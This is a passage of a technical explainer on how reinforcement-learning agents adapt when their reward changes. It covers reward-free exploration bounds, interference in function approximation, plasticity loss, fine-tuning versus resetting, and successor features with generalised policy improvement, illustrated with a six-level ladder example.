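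Occasional random actions eventually let the Q-learner adapt, but slowly. If it picks a random action one time in ten, it takes the action it rates lower 5 per cent of the time. To reach level 5 it must do this twice in a row, after three ordinary climbs, which happens about once in 467 episodes. One success is not enough, because the agent updates its entry for climbing from level 4 before it receives the payout at level 5. It needs a second visit to the top and then another to level 4 before it rates climbing higher at every level. This takes about 960 episodes on average, compared with five for the agent with full coverage.

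Exploring entirely at random does not work in general. A random agent reaches the top of this ladder once in 32 episodes, but on a ladder with 30 climbs it would do so about once in a billion episodes. The agent needs a way to explore deliberately before it knows which reward will matter.

### How much exploration is enough for any reward?

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in the environment and records what happens without seeing any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must produce a good policy from its records alone.

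Their algorithm explores by setting its own rewards. For each state and each step of the episode, it gives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and runs an existing learning algorithm on this task. This produces a set of policies that together reach every state that is reasonably easy to reach. The agent then runs policies drawn at random from this set and estimates the dynamics from the transition counts. When given a reward function, the agent runs value iteration on the estimated model.

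Some states are too hard to reach for exploration to produce good estimates of them. The algorithm may ignore any state that every policy reaches with a probability below $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the loss the agent can tolerate. With rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring one such state at one step adds at most $H$ times that probability to the loss. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, so together they add at most $\epsilon/2$.

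The number of episodes that suffices is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{S^4 A H^7}{\epsilon}.$$

The second term matters less once $\epsilon$ is small enough. In the first term, doubling the number of actions doubles the data needed, doubling the number of states quadruples it, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by 32. With high probability, the same data then work for every reward function, however many the agent receives later.

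Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. Learning for one known reward takes about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$, so preparing for every possible reward takes about $S$ times as many. If the agent knows the reward, it only has to learn which action does better on average. If the reward could later fall on any combination of next states, the agent has to learn each action's whole distribution over those states, which has up to $S$ entries.

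Later work in the same year reduced the dependence on the horizon. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, drop the invented goals. Their agent, RF-UCRL, keeps an upper limit on how wrong its model could make any Q-value, for any policy and any reward:

$$E_h(s,a) = \min\Big(\gamma\sigma,\;\; \gamma\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{n}} + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{b} E_{h+1}(s',b)\Big).$$

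Here $n$ is how often the agent has tried the action in that state at step $h$, $\hat p$ is its estimate of the dynamics, $\sigma$ is the largest total reward still possible after that step, and $\beta$ grows slowly with $n$ and with the confidence required. This is again a Bellman equation, with uncertainty in place of reward. The agent always takes the action with the largest $E$, so it explores the parts of the environment it knows least, and it stops when the limit at the starting state falls to $\epsilon/2$. To succeed with probability $1-\delta$, it needs on the order of $(SAH^4/\epsilon^2)(\log(1/\delta) + S)$ episodes. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ménard and colleagues then removed another factor of $H$ with an exploration bonus that shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The number of episodes then grows as $H^3$, compared with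 $H^2$ in Jin and colleagues' lower bound.

Knowing which rewards are possible can further reduce the number of episodes needed. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an algorithm by Zhang and others that prepares for only $N$ possible reward functions and needs about $H^5SA\log N/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The factor of $S^2$ becomes $S\log N$, so the algorithm needs fewer episodes than RF-UCRL when there are many more states than steps. A payout threshold limited to a few levels fits this case well, since $N$ is then the number of levels.

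None of these formulas predicts how much data a particular problem needs. For the ladder, with six levels, two actions, six steps and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the payout, RF-UCRL's formula gives about 14 million episodes at 95 per cent confidence. In practice, six episodes are enough, one ending at each level, because every action on the ladder has only one possible outcome. The bounds also have to cover environments where outcomes are random and states are hard to reach.

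### Where tables stop working

A table keeps its entries separate, so the ladder agent's failures at level 3 don't change its entries for level 5, and those entries let it recover. Sutton and Barto consider exact replanning practical for problems with millions of states.

The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Backgammon has over $10^{20}$ positions, so a single sweep at a million positions per second would take about three million years. (Sutton and Barto give a much lower bound, "over a thousand years".) Prioritised sweeping can skip states that haven't changed, but it still needs a list of distinct states and of which ones lead to which. Such a table would also take a huge amount of memory, as Machado points out.

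Irrelevant detail slows adaptation even when the table is small. Suppose the ladder agent's state also includes the day of the week, which has no effect. The table has seven copies of every entry, and what the agent learns on Monday doesn't change its entries for Tuesday. After the threshold rises, it fails four times on each day of the week, 28 times in all. With ten irrelevant yes-or-no variables instead, it would fail 4,096 times.

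## What does function approximation help and harm when the reward changes?

Adding the day of the week to the ladder agent's state raised its failures from 4 to 28, because it had to correct its table separately for each day. With function approximation, an agent whose features leave out the day would fail only 4 times, because every update would apply to all seven days. But an update can also change values that were already right.

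### How an update spreads

Let $\hat v(s)$ be the estimated value of state $s$, and let $\delta(s)$ be the error that experience reveals there, meaning the target minus the estimate. A gradient step adds $\alpha\,\delta(s)\,\nabla\hat v(s)$ to the parameters, where $\alpha$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla\hat v(s)$ lists how sensitive the estimate is to each parameter. If the step is small, the estimate in another state $u$ changes by

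$$\hat v_{\text{new}}(u) - \hat v_{\text{old}}(u) \approx \alpha\,\delta(s)\,\nabla\hat v(s)^\top \nabla\hat v(u).$$

The spread is therefore proportional to the inner product of the two gradients. In a table, every state has its own parameter, so this product is zero for any two different states. In the linear case, the gradient is the state's feature vector, so the product is $\mathbf x(s)^\top \mathbf x(u)$ and the formula is exact. In a neural network, the gradients depend on the current parameters, so the pattern of spreading changes as the network learns.

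Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call this inner product function interference. Whether the spread helps also depends on the errors. To first order, an update at $s$ reduces the squared error at $u$ if

$$\delta(s)\,\delta(u)\,\nabla\hat v(s)^\top \nabla\hat v(u) > 0.$$

When the value estimates of two states have gradients that point in similar directions, an update to one estimate moves the other the same way. This helps if both estimates are too high or both are too low, and harms if one is too high and the other too low. After a reward change, shared parameters speed up relearning where the values of similar-looking states have changed in the same direction.

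### A straight line on the ladder

Suppose an agent uses two features, the constant 1 and the level, to estimate the value of cashing in. A least-squares fit to the payouts for threshold 3 gives the line $-1.43 + 2.57 \times \text{level}$. The threshold then rises to 5, and the agent cashes in at level 3 and receives nothing. The table shows its estimates before and after one update with a step size of 0.05.

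| Level | New payout | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | –1.43 | –1.74 | –0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.14 | –0.11 | –1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.71 | 1.51 | –2.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.29 | 3.14 | –3.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.86 | 4.77 | –4.09 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.43 | 6.40 | –5.03 |

The estimate at level 3 was 6.29 too high. The inner product of level 3's features with themselves is $1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$, so the estimate there falls by $0.05 \times 6.29 \times 10 = 3.14$. The inner product with level 5's features is $1 + 3 \times 5 = 16$, so the estimate at level 5 falls by 5.03, even though level 5 still gives a reward. That estimate started 1.43 too high, so the first 1.43 of the fall corrects it, but the rest leaves it 3.60 too low. If the agent keeps failing at level 3 and tries nothing else, its estimate for level 5 falls to 1.37.

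More varied experience would help only partly, because no straight line fits the new payouts. The best-fitting line gives 5.24 at level 5 and 3.81 at level 4, where the payout is zero. Even before the change, the old line gave cashing in at level 3 a value of 6.29, while climbing was worth 9, so an agent with correct climbing values would have climbed past level 3, the best place to stop.

With a different choice of features, the agent generalises correctly from the same failure. One feature equals 1 at levels 0 to 2, a second equals 1 at levels 3 and 4, and a third equals 1 at level 5. Each is 0 elsewhere. These features fit the old payouts exactly. Levels 3 and 4 share a feature, so a failure at level 3 lowers both estimates equally, and it doesn't change the estimate for level 5. If the agent otherwise works like the Q-learner in the previous section, with a step size of 0.1 and a separate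 entry for each climb, it fails twice instead of four times, and its regret halves to 11.8.

This works only because the new threshold lies on the boundary between two groups. If the threshold had risen to 4, the failures at level 3 would also have discouraged the agent from stopping at level 4. It would then climb to the top every time and earn 5.90, whereas stopping at level 4 is worth 6.56.

An even more compact agent could keep the old Q-function and learn a single weight that multiplies it. If the payout halves, one lower-than-predicted reward scales down all the values by the same factor, so the agent never mistakenly climbs past level 3, as the tabular agent does. If the threshold rises to 5, each failure also scales down all the values but leaves their order unchanged, so the agent keeps cashing in at level 3 forever.

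Di Castro and Mannor (2010), in *Adaptive Bases for Reinforcement Learning*, write that the success of function approximation depends mainly on choosing appropriate features. They let the agent adjust its features too, but more slowly than its weights and policy, and prove that all three converge. Their analysis assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't cover how the features should respond when the reward changes.

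### How far updates spread in trained networks

Bengio and colleagues measured how far updates spread in neural networks in two sets of experiments. In the first, an agent started with an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre of a small photograph. At each step it could move the window to reveal more of the image or guess which of ten classes the image belonged to. The episode ended after a correct guess or 20 steps. They trained agents with a form of Q-learning on between 20 and 50,000 images, and trained ordinary image classifiers with the same network designs for comparison.

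They then compared function interference with the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. In the classifiers, more interference went with a larger gap (correlation above 0.9). In the Q-learning agents, the correlation was too weak to show a clear trend across all runs, but among agents with equally large training sets it became strongly negative once there was enough data. Among these agents, those whose updates spread least tended to generalise worst, as one would expect if they were memorising. The number of training images affected the gap much more than anything else.

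The second set of experiments used recordings of expert play in three Atari video games. Some networks learned from fixed targets, such as the values from a fully trained network. Others learned by Q-learning, in which the targets come partly from the network's own estimates. Bengio and colleagues measured how an update at one state changed the error at states up to 30 steps earlier or later in the recording. With fixed targets, an update typically reduced the error up to about ten steps away. With Q-learning, the reduction was less than a tenth as large and faded faster, and with two of the optimisers it became a slight increase. They conclude that Q-learning produces networks that memorise, "not unlike table lookup".

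They attribute this to conflicting errors between neighbouring states, which arise when an agent learns from its own estimates. They illustrate this with two sequences of value estimates for consecutive states, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. There are no rewards and no discounting, so each state's target is the estimate for the next state. In the first sequence, every estimate is 1 too low, so an update that raises them all together is right for every state. In the second, the errors alternate between +1 and –1, so an update that moves neighbouring estimates in the same direction is wrong for half the states. Targets that rely more on rewards received and less on the next estimate reduce the conflict. Bengio and colleagues found in one of the games that the gradients of neighbouring states became more alike as they shifted the targets in this direction.

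*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also finds that value-based agents make updates similar to those of a lookup table. Policy-gradient agents, which adjust their policy directly, learn representations in which an update at one state has a larger effect on the policy at other states.

None of these experiments changed the reward. If the results carry over to a changed reward, a Q-learning network would show less of the damage that the straight line showed at level 5, but also less of the sharing that let one failure correct levels 3 and 4 together, so it might need almost as many failures as a table. How far a single update spreads is also weak evidence about the effect of millions of updates. In experiments on sequences of Atari games, described in the next part, agents that returned to a game had forgotten how to play it.

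### Networks that become harder to train

Unlike two tables with the same entries, two networks with the same outputs may learn a new reward at different speeds, as Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) point out in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One network may output 0 everywhere because the weights of its final layer are 0, and another because the inputs to its ReLUs are always negative. The first can learn a new target easily. In the second, a small change to the weights going into a ReLU doesn't change its output, so the gradient for those weights is 0 and learning stalls.

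Lyle and colleagues measure how well a network can still learn by training it on a random new target $f$ for a fixed number of steps and recording the error that remains:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(g_{\mathbf w'}(x) - f(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $g_{\mathbf w'}$ is the network after this training. They call $C$ the target-fitting capacity, although a higher number means that the network learns less well. A network suffers capacity loss if this error grows as the network goes through a sequence of earlier targets.

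In one test for capacity loss, a network learned to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The target network was then replaced with a new random one, and this was repeated 30 times without resetting the learner. Small networks fitted the later targets less and less well. Networks with about a million parameters fitted them better, because training on the earlier targets helped. Whether capacity loss occurs therefore depends on the network's size relative to the difficulty of its task.

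The next experiment tested how well saved copies of three kinds of value-based Atari agents, taken from different points in training, could fit random targets in 50,000 steps. In most games, the later copies fit them modestly worse on average. Each agent had trained on a single game with an unchanging reward, so its training targets had moved only because its policy and value estimates had improved. An agent can therefore lose some capacity to fit new targets before its reward changes.

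Sparse rewards also made networks worse on a second measure, feature rank. To compute it, Lyle and colleagues collect the outputs of the last hidden layer for many states and count the directions in which those outputs vary by more than a small amount (more precisely, the singular values above a cutoff). If the rank is low, a network retrained only in its final layer can barely tell states apart. The rank collapsed in some agents playing Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, but not in Pong, which rewards the agent often. On hard games, agents with a low rank scored less than half the average human score. A high rank seemed to be necessary for a good score, though it did not guarantee one.

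A rising payout threshold could cause the same problem. An agent that keeps failing after the change trains on a long run of zero rewards, so its network may be slow to learn from the payout once it reaches the new threshold. These experiments did not test that case, but it resembles the conditions under which the ranks collapsed.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) looked at much larger changes. The agent, Rainbow, is a highly tuned descendant of the deep Q-network (DQN), the standard neural version of Q-learning. It played each Atari game for 20 million frames, moved to the next without being reset, and returned to the first after five or ten games. It did fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits it learned more slowly and usually ended with a worse policy, until in some games it did not improve at all.

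Inactive units in the network may explain this. In the game Alien, the weights changed only 20 per cent as much on the tenth visit as on the first, compared with 75 per cent for an agent that had played only Alien for as long. The errors were still large, so the network had much left to learn. But fewer than 1 per cent of the units in some layers were still active, and an inactive ReLU passes no gradient back to its incoming weights.

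This decline in the ability to learn is usually called loss of plasticity. It also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrates a severe case in networks that learn thousands of image classification tasks in sequence, where there is no agent whose changing behaviour could be the cause.

It is uncertain how far this applies when only the reward changes, because switching Atari games also changes the images and the dynamics. Abbas and colleagues also tried a milder test, switching between modes of the same game, and found clear loss of plasticity in only one of three games, Breakout. The worst-affected Breakout modes were mostly those that gave the player new ways to control the ball, which changes the dynamics. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and beat its earlier scores. Each result comes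 from only about five runs, since a single experiment could take over a month. The evidence suggests that a network will often cope with one change of reward and that a long series of large changes is the greater danger.

### Remedies, and what the 2026 studies add

As a remedy, Abbas and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a pair of units, one that receives the original input and one that receives its negative. One of the two is active unless the input is exactly 0. About half the units then stayed active, and Rainbow matched or exceeded its earlier performance on every return to the five games. A version with fewer parameters also worked, so the larger network wasn't the reason. The agent still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it.

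Lyle and colleagues instead add ten extra outputs to the network and train them to match scaled-up copies of their initial values. This stops the hidden layers from drifting too far from their initial, flexible state. On average, it improved Rainbow's scores over 57 Atari games, with a large gain in Montezuma's Revenge, but it slowed learning in a few games such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed most of these slowdowns, which suggests that the original networks were too small to both learn the game and match the extra targets.

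*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) lists other approaches, including reinitialising units that have fallen out of use, adding new parameters, changing the optimiser and normalising the activity of each layer. These don't always combine well. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks and added noise to their observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. But at every level of observation noise, resetting parts of the network and normalising its layers did worse than resetting alone. In the hardest conditions, instability in temporal-difference learning replaced gradual plasticity loss as the main problem, and a remedy for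 plasticity loss may not fix it.

Researchers also haven't agreed on what causes plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (April 2026) starts from the fact that whenever the agent's targets change, a new training problem begins with the weights left over from the last one. It derives two causal mechanisms from this and proposes a remedy called Sample Weight Decay. In October, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues still wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that researchers had found many measures that correlate with the loss but had not clearly identified its causes. The team studied agents that draw their actions from a bell curve around a preferred action, and found that the curve's width significantly affects how much plasticity the agent loses. An agent's exploration setting could therefore affect both how soon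 it discovers a new reward and how well it can learn from it.

Much of the laboratory evidence may overstate how much plasticity networks lose when rewards change slowly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that earlier studies relied on artificially abrupt task switches, and shows in theory and in experiments that networks can keep their plasticity when tasks change gradually. Blending the old task into the new one also reduced the harm from an otherwise abrupt switch. A designer who controls the reward could therefore move a payout in small steps. A payout threshold is harder to change gradually, because moving it by even one level removes a whole payout at once.

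### Fine-tuning, resetting or starting afresh

After the reward changes, we can continue training all of a network's weights (fine-tuning), keep the earlier layers and replace the last one, or discard everything. Keeping the old weights can be worse than starting from zero. On the ladder, we can compare the two starting points by summing the squared differences between their predictions and the new payouts at all six levels. If the threshold rises to 4, the total is 60 for the threshold-3 line and 200 for a line that predicts 0 everywhere, so the old line is the better starting point. If the threshold rises to 5, the totals are 137 and 100, so starting from zero is better. Squared error doesn't account for exploration, however, and an agent that predicts 0 everywhere predicts no gain from climbing.

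Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, compared the options on Atari games and on Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. They scored each attempt by the area under its learning curve relative to that of a network trained from scratch, so a positive score means the old weights helped. On Atari, they replaced the last layer with a randomly initialised one and fine-tuned the whole network. The old weights helped in only 28 of 90 pairs of games with one learning algorithm, and most scores were close to zero with a second.

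They then made four versions of Catch that differed in the size of the paddle or in how the game looked on screen. Fine-tuning lost to starting afresh in all 12 pairings. It even did badly when the new game was identical to the old one, as these scores show:

| Method | Standard game | Smaller paddle | Noisy screen | Mirrored screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer, rest frozen | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
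| New last layer, everything fine-tuned | 0.02 | –0.22 | 0.39 | –0.24 |

The features were evidently good enough, because training only the last layer worked almost at once. Sabatelli and Geurts think the trouble comes from training a random last layer together with layers already adapted to a task. Plausibly, the random layer's large early errors pass back and damage the good features before the last layer has learned to use them. The positive score of 0.39 is also misleading, because that network learned faster at first but ended up catching only about 80 per cent of the balls, while a network trained from scratch caught nearly all.

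This makes a strong case for freezing the earlier layers when they already provide what the task needs, but after a reward change they may not. Lyle and colleagues note that training tends to give similar features to inputs with similar targets, which can make those inputs harder to separate when their values diverge. With the ladder's threshold at 3, levels 3 and 4 have the same Q-values (9 for climbing and 10 for cashing in), so a network could fit them perfectly with identical features. If the threshold then rises to 4, the best policy is to climb at level 3 and cash in at level 4. Learning that policy would require fine-tuning the earlier layers or training a new network, because a new last layer on the old features would receive the same input at both levels.

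Fine-tuning most clearly beats training from scratch when the old behaviour leads to rewards that an untrained agent would hardly ever find. In a fifth version of Catch, Sabatelli and Geurts rewarded the agent only when it had caught five balls in a row. This version comes closest to changing the reward alone, and it acts much like a higher reward threshold. A network trained from scratch never improved, while one that had first learned the standard game did. An agent that catches one ball in four by chance would catch five in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so an untrained network gets almost nothing to learn from. Sabatelli and Geurts attribute the benefit of fine-tuning to the properties of the new task rather than the quality of the old features.

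An agent can keep a pretrained policy and learn its value function from scratch. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* on six tasks with simulated robot arms. Every agent started with a policy trained on expert demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning. Half the agents also started with a Q-function trained on the demonstrations, and the other half with a random one. The pretrained Q-function gave little or no advantage, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped early on, the lead later disappeared.

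The reward stayed the same in these tests, so an outdated reward can't explain the result. Dong and colleagues argue that the pretrained Q-function had learned the value of the original policy, whereas fine-tuning needs the values of the better policy it is working towards. The mismatch remained even when the original policy succeeded nearly every time, and three ways of improving the Q-function on the old data failed to remove it. Training several slightly different policies on the demonstrations and collecting experience from all of them did help, which gave the Q-function a wider range of actions to learn from. On average, performance was 1.26 times as high as with the ordinary pretrained Q-function. If the reward had changed too, the old Q-function would have been out of date about both the policy and the reward, which strengthens the case for keeping a useful policy and relearning its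 values.

Resetting the network looks best when the new reward is easy to find and the network has already been through many changes. Abbas and colleagues compared Rainbow with a hypothetical agent that resets completely at every switch, whose performance they simulated by repeating the learning curve from the first visit to each game. Rainbow fell further and further behind, even though the reset agent never benefits from earlier learning. *Reset & Distill* (2024) tries to reset without losing that learning. It finds that earlier tasks often make later ones harder to learn, and it combines resets with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. In its experiments, this counters both the harm from old weights and the forgetting that a plain reset would cause.

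All of these methods still need new experience to learn how the changed reward affects each value. They must also deal with any outdated rewards left in the agent's replay memory. Only a network that takes the reward as an input can respond before it collects new experience.

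## How do successor features evaluate old policies under a new reward?

An agent with successor features calculates the value of each old policy under a new reward by multiplying its stored forecasts by the new rewards, without learning anything more about the dynamics. This calculation does not give the value of the best policy, and most of the disagreement about successor features comes from that limitation.

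### From counting visits to predicting features

Peter Dayan introduced the idea in 1993 as the successor representation. Malekzadeh, Salimibeni and colleagues (2022), in *AKF-SR*, describe it as the discounted number of visits an agent can expect to make to each state $s'$ if it starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \mathbb{1}(s_k = s')\Big].$$

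The indicator $\mathbb{1}(s_k = s')$ equals 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at step $k$ and 0 otherwise. On the ladder, the old policy for threshold 3 starts at level 0, climbs to level 3 and stops. Its discounted visit counts are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for levels 0 to 3, and 0 for levels 4 and 5. If every visit to a state gave a fixed reward, the policy's value would be the sum over states of each count multiplied by that state's reward. After a reward change, the agent would only have to relearn the rewards.

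Visit counts alone don't work for the ladder, because the agent visits level 3 both when it cashes in there and when it climbs past. It has to count the event that pays, which is cashing in at a particular level. Barreto and colleagues allow for this by replacing visits with features $\phi(s,a)$, a list of numbers describing what happens in a step. (Their features can also depend on the next state.) They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

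$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mathbf w.$$

The weights $\mathbf w$ say how much each feature pays. Substituting this into the definition of a Q-value gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k \phi(s_k,a_k)^\top \mathbf w\Big] = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k \phi(s_k,a_k)\Big]^\top \mathbf w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top \mathbf w.$$

The reward weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the expectation. The remaining expectation, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, is the list of successor features, which depends on the dynamics and the policy but not on the weights.

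In the ladder example, each level has one feature, which equals 1 when the agent cashes in at that level and 0 otherwise. With the threshold at 3, the weights for levels 0 to 5 are 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10. Under the old policy, climbing from level 0 leads to cashing in at level 3 three steps later, so the successor features for that climb are 0.729 for level 3 and 0 for the rest. Multiplying each by its weight and adding the results gives 7.29, as before.

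Successor features satisfy their own Bellman equation:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \psi^\pi(s',\pi(s')).$$

Each feature plays the part that the reward plays in the ordinary equation. Any method that learns value functions can therefore learn successor features, though it has to learn one value function per feature. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a table of Dayan's visit counts has 4 million entries, as many as a full model of the dynamics, while four features need only 16,000. Barreto and colleagues point out that there is no use in having more features than there are transitions that can pay a reward. (In continuous spaces, a distribution over future states called the successor measure takes the place of the visit counts.)

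### Learning the new weights

If the agent knows the new payouts, it can write down the weights at once. Otherwise it has to collect some rewards and choose the weights that minimise the average squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r - \phi(s,a)^\top \mathbf w\big)^2\Big].$$

Learning the new reward weights is ordinary regression, with one unknown per feature. It can be much faster than relearning a value function because the agent doesn't have to propagate reward information back through earlier states. When the agent corrects a weight, the values of all states that lead to that feature change together.

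However, the regression can only correct the weights of features the agent encounters. Suppose the ladder's threshold rises from 3 to 5 and nobody tells the agent. Even if it has all the successor features it needs and replaces each weight with the latest reward, it must fail once at level 3 and once at level 4, like the Dyna agent that planned fully between episodes. If the threshold instead falls to 2, the agent doesn't notice, and neither would a Q-learner. Giving levels 3 and 4 a single feature would again let one failure correct both, but the agent could then not represent a reward given at only one of them.

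### Combining old policies

Given the new weights, an agent with a library of old policies can work out the value of each. It could follow the best one from start to finish. Barreto and colleagues propose generalised policy improvement (GPI), which compares the policies again in every state:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a}\, \max_{i}\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top \mathbf w.$$

For each action, the agent estimates how much reward it would get by taking that action now and then following whichever old policy is best from there. It takes the action with the highest estimate. It repeats this in each new state, so it may never follow any old policy for more than one step.

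They prove that if every stored Q-value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the combined policy satisfies

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

for every state and action. With exact values, GPI therefore does at least as well as every policy in the library, from every state. To see why, compare an agent that follows the best old policy from now on with one that makes a GPI choice at the next step and only then follows an old policy. The second agent can always choose the action the old policy would have taken, so it can't do worse. Repeating the argument one step at a time replaces the whole old policy with GPI choices.

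The error term can be large enough to make this guarantee useless. With a discount of 0.9, errors of 0.5 in the ladder's Q-values allow a loss of up to 10, which is the whole reward. Overestimates are the main danger because GPI picks the action with the highest value under any policy in the library, so a single policy with an inflated value can decide the action.

### The ladder with one old policy

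Suppose the agent has stored only the old policy for threshold 3 and has access to the exact new payouts. The table shows what climbing leads to under this policy. It also shows the values GPI compares when the threshold moves to 2 or 5, with the value for climbing listed first and the value for cashing in second.

| Level | What climbing leads to | Threshold 2 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 × payout at level 3 | 7.29 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
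| 1 | 0.81 × payout at level 3 | 8.10 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 × payout at level 3 | 9 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 × payout at level 4 | 9 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 × payout at level 5 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 0 |
| 5 | – | – / 10 | – / 10 |

When the threshold falls to 2, GPI produces the best policy: the agent climbs from levels 0 and 1 and cashes in at level 2, earning 8.10. The table lists a value of only 7.29 for climbing from level 0 because it assumes the agent keeps following the old policy. GPI earns more than its own estimate because it switches away from that policy at level 2.

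When the threshold rises to 5, every action at levels 0 to 3 has a value of 0, because the old policy always stops too early and its forecast never includes the payout. The agent's behaviour then depends on how it breaks ties. If it prefers to climb, it reaches the top. If it flips a coin at each level, it gets there one time in 16 on average. If it keeps its old action, it cashes in at level 3 and earns nothing. None of these outcomes violates the guarantee, since the old policy also earns 0.

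Adding the policy that climbs to the top and cashes in there fixes this. Its values for climbing from levels 0 to 4 are 5.90, 6.56, 7.29, 8.10 and 9, so GPI climbs all the way. A policy that climbs to level 4 and stops would not help, because its forecast from the lower levels also includes no payout at level 5.

The climb-to-the-top policy alone is enough for every position of the threshold. Below the threshold, climbing has a positive value and cashing in has no value. At or above it, cashing in is worth 10 and climbing is worth at most 9. A single policy can therefore be a good library for a family of rewards if its route passes every place where the reward might be and the agent can collect the reward on the way.

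That policy fails if the only reward is for cashing in at exactly level 3, because its forecast from levels 0 to 2 includes only the reward at level 5. A library of five policies, one heading for each level from 1 to 5, covers every set of rewards for cashing in. Any plan on this ladder is a choice of where to stop, and the library has a forecast for stopping at each level above the agent.

Exploration can also solve this problem. Suppose the stored forecast describes a version of the old policy that randomly takes its less preferred action 5 per cent of the time. This policy sometimes climbs past levels 3 and 4, so climbing from level 0 has a value of about 0.013 under the new threshold, while cashing in has a value of 0. Climbing is also worth more than cashing in at every other level up to 4. With exact forecasts, GPI would therefore climb to the top using this one policy. In practice,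 the agent would have to estimate very rare events accurately enough to tell 0.013 from 0.

### How close must an old task be?

GPI's guarantee compares the agent with its library, which may contain only bad policies. Barreto and colleagues prove another bound that compares it with the best policy for the new task. If the library holds an optimal policy for each of several old tasks, with weights $\mathbf w_j$, then

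$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert \mathbf w - \mathbf w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector and $\epsilon$ is again the largest error in the stored values. The proof starts from the loss bound for keeping an old policy and notes that no reward can change by more than $\phi_{\max}$ times the distance between the two lists of weights. GPI does at least as well as the policy from the nearest old task, apart from the error term.

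For the ladder with only the old policy stored, raising the threshold from 3 to 5 changes two weights by 10 each. The distance between the old and new lists of weights is $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14.1, and $\phi_{\max}$ is 1, so the bound on the loss is about 283, although no value on the ladder exceeds 10. This is looser than the bound of 200 from the largest reward change alone, because the distance counts the lost payouts at both levels and the agent can collect only one. Giving levels 3 and 4 a shared feature would bring the bound back to 200 without changing the task. When the threshold falls to 2, the bound is also 200, but the actual loss is 0.

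When building a library of policies, it matters more whether the policies reach the places that might have a payout than whether their old rewards resemble the new one. On the ladder, using the bound to guarantee a loss below 1 would mean solving enough tasks that any new one is within 0.05 of one of them. A regular grid of tasks that fine, with six payouts between 0 and 10, has about 200 trillion points, but the five policies above lose nothing on any of them.

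Barreto and colleagues also suggest using the distance to save memory. The agent could store a new set of successor features only if the new weights are far enough from all the old ones, or replace the nearest old set when memory is full. The ladder shows a risk in this rule too. A task with a single reward of 100 at the top is farther from the threshold-5 task than the threshold-3 task is, but its policy is exactly the one that threshold 5 needs.

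### Collecting objects and reaching targets

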